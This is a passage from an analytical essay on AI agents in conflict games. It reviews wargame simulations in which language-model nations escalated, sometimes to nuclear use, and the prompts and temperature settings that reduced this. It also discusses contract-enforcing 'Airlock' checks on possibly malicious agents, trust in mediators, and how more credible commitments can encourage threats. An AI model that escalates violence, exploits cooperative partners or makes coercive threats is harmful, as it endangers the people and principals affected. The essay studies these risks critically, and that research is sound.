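| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Plan how to balance goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A fifth change, a short summary of research on escalation, reduced the score by only 8%. It warned the model that rivals may see its forces as threatening and may misread its actions, which is the main lesson of the spiral model. Asking the model to plan for de-escalation worked much better than this warning.

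With the de-escalation prompt, the model never used nuclear weapons, and violent actions fell by more than 80%. But the nations still escalated as the game went on. On the last day their average score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because it comes from one small model, with ten simulations of each version. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so an agent that gives up everything its principal cares about would score well on their scale.

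Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, so it can remove rare and extreme choices. But if the most likely answer is to attack, a lower temperature will make attacks more common.

### Would these remedies work between real rivals?

Contracts did well in Tewolde and colleagues' games partly because the experimenters' software carried out every payment. Companies can use courts or payment services in a similar way. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a stricter system for AI agents, in which a program called an Airlock allows an action only after checking a proof that it respects the contract. The Airlock can, for example, hold a payment until an agent proves that the work is complete. The guarantee covers even malicious agents, because the check does not depend on their motives.

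But the Airlock can stop only the actions that pass through it, and both sides must trust the third party that runs it. A buyer and a seller could probably find such a party. Two nuclear powers would have much more difficulty, and neither would be likely to let an outsider control its missiles.

In the earlier example of shifting power, the rising agent, R, could get 0.75 by fighting later and 0.6 by keeping its promise, so any penalty above 0.15 would give it reason to keep the promise. But someone would have to collect that penalty when R was strongest, so it would be hard to enforce just when it was needed. Agents that read each other's code don't need an outside enforcer, but they must know that the same code will run later.

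Agents also have to trust the mediator. In the experiments, it always followed its published plan. Suppose A fears that the mediator secretly works for B and might cooperate on A's behalf while B defects. With the usual payoffs, A gets 2 by delegating to an honest mediator, 0 by delegating to a dishonest one, and 1 by defecting without the mediator. A should delegate if it thinks the mediator is more than 50% likely to be honest. If betrayal would leave A with −10, as it might in a military crisis, A would have to be about 92% sure.

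An agent that shows restraint alone invites exploitation. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments that often cooperated. It was also the only model to score worse on average than if everyone had defected. Contracts didn't always protect generous agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed, though this average is very uncertain.

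Elbaum and Panter gave all eight nations the same prompt or temperature, so their results don't show whether a restrained agent would be safe among unrestrained ones. A better test would give the de-escalation prompt to only one nation and measure how well it achieved its goals. Conditional restraint should be safer, since the learning agents that committed only to mutually acceptable plans could cooperate with each other and still refuse a plan that exploited them.

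A remedy that would work perfectly if agents fully adopted it may do harm if they adopt it only partly. For example, more credible commitments can encourage threats, so Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that a modest improvement in credibility could increase the total damage from conflict. They cite unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

In a simple example of how this could happen, A can demand 20 units from B and threaten a fight in which A would lose 10 units and B would lose 50. Half of all Bs never give in to threats, and the other half give in if they expect to lose more by refusing. A can't tell which kind it faces.

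Suppose first that A follows through on its commitment to fight only 30% of the time and otherwise backs down. B then loses an average of 15 by refusing, which is less than 20, so no B pays. A would only lose by making threats, so it makes none, and there are no fights.

Now suppose that better technology makes the commitment hold 50% of the time. B then loses an average of 25 by refusing, so half of all Bs pay. A expects to gain 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 from each threat, so it starts to threaten everyone. A quarter of the threats end in a fight in which the two sides lose 60 units in total, so the average loss is 15 units per threat. If A could also see which Bs never give in, it would threaten only the others. The fights would stop, but half of all Bs would still have to pay.
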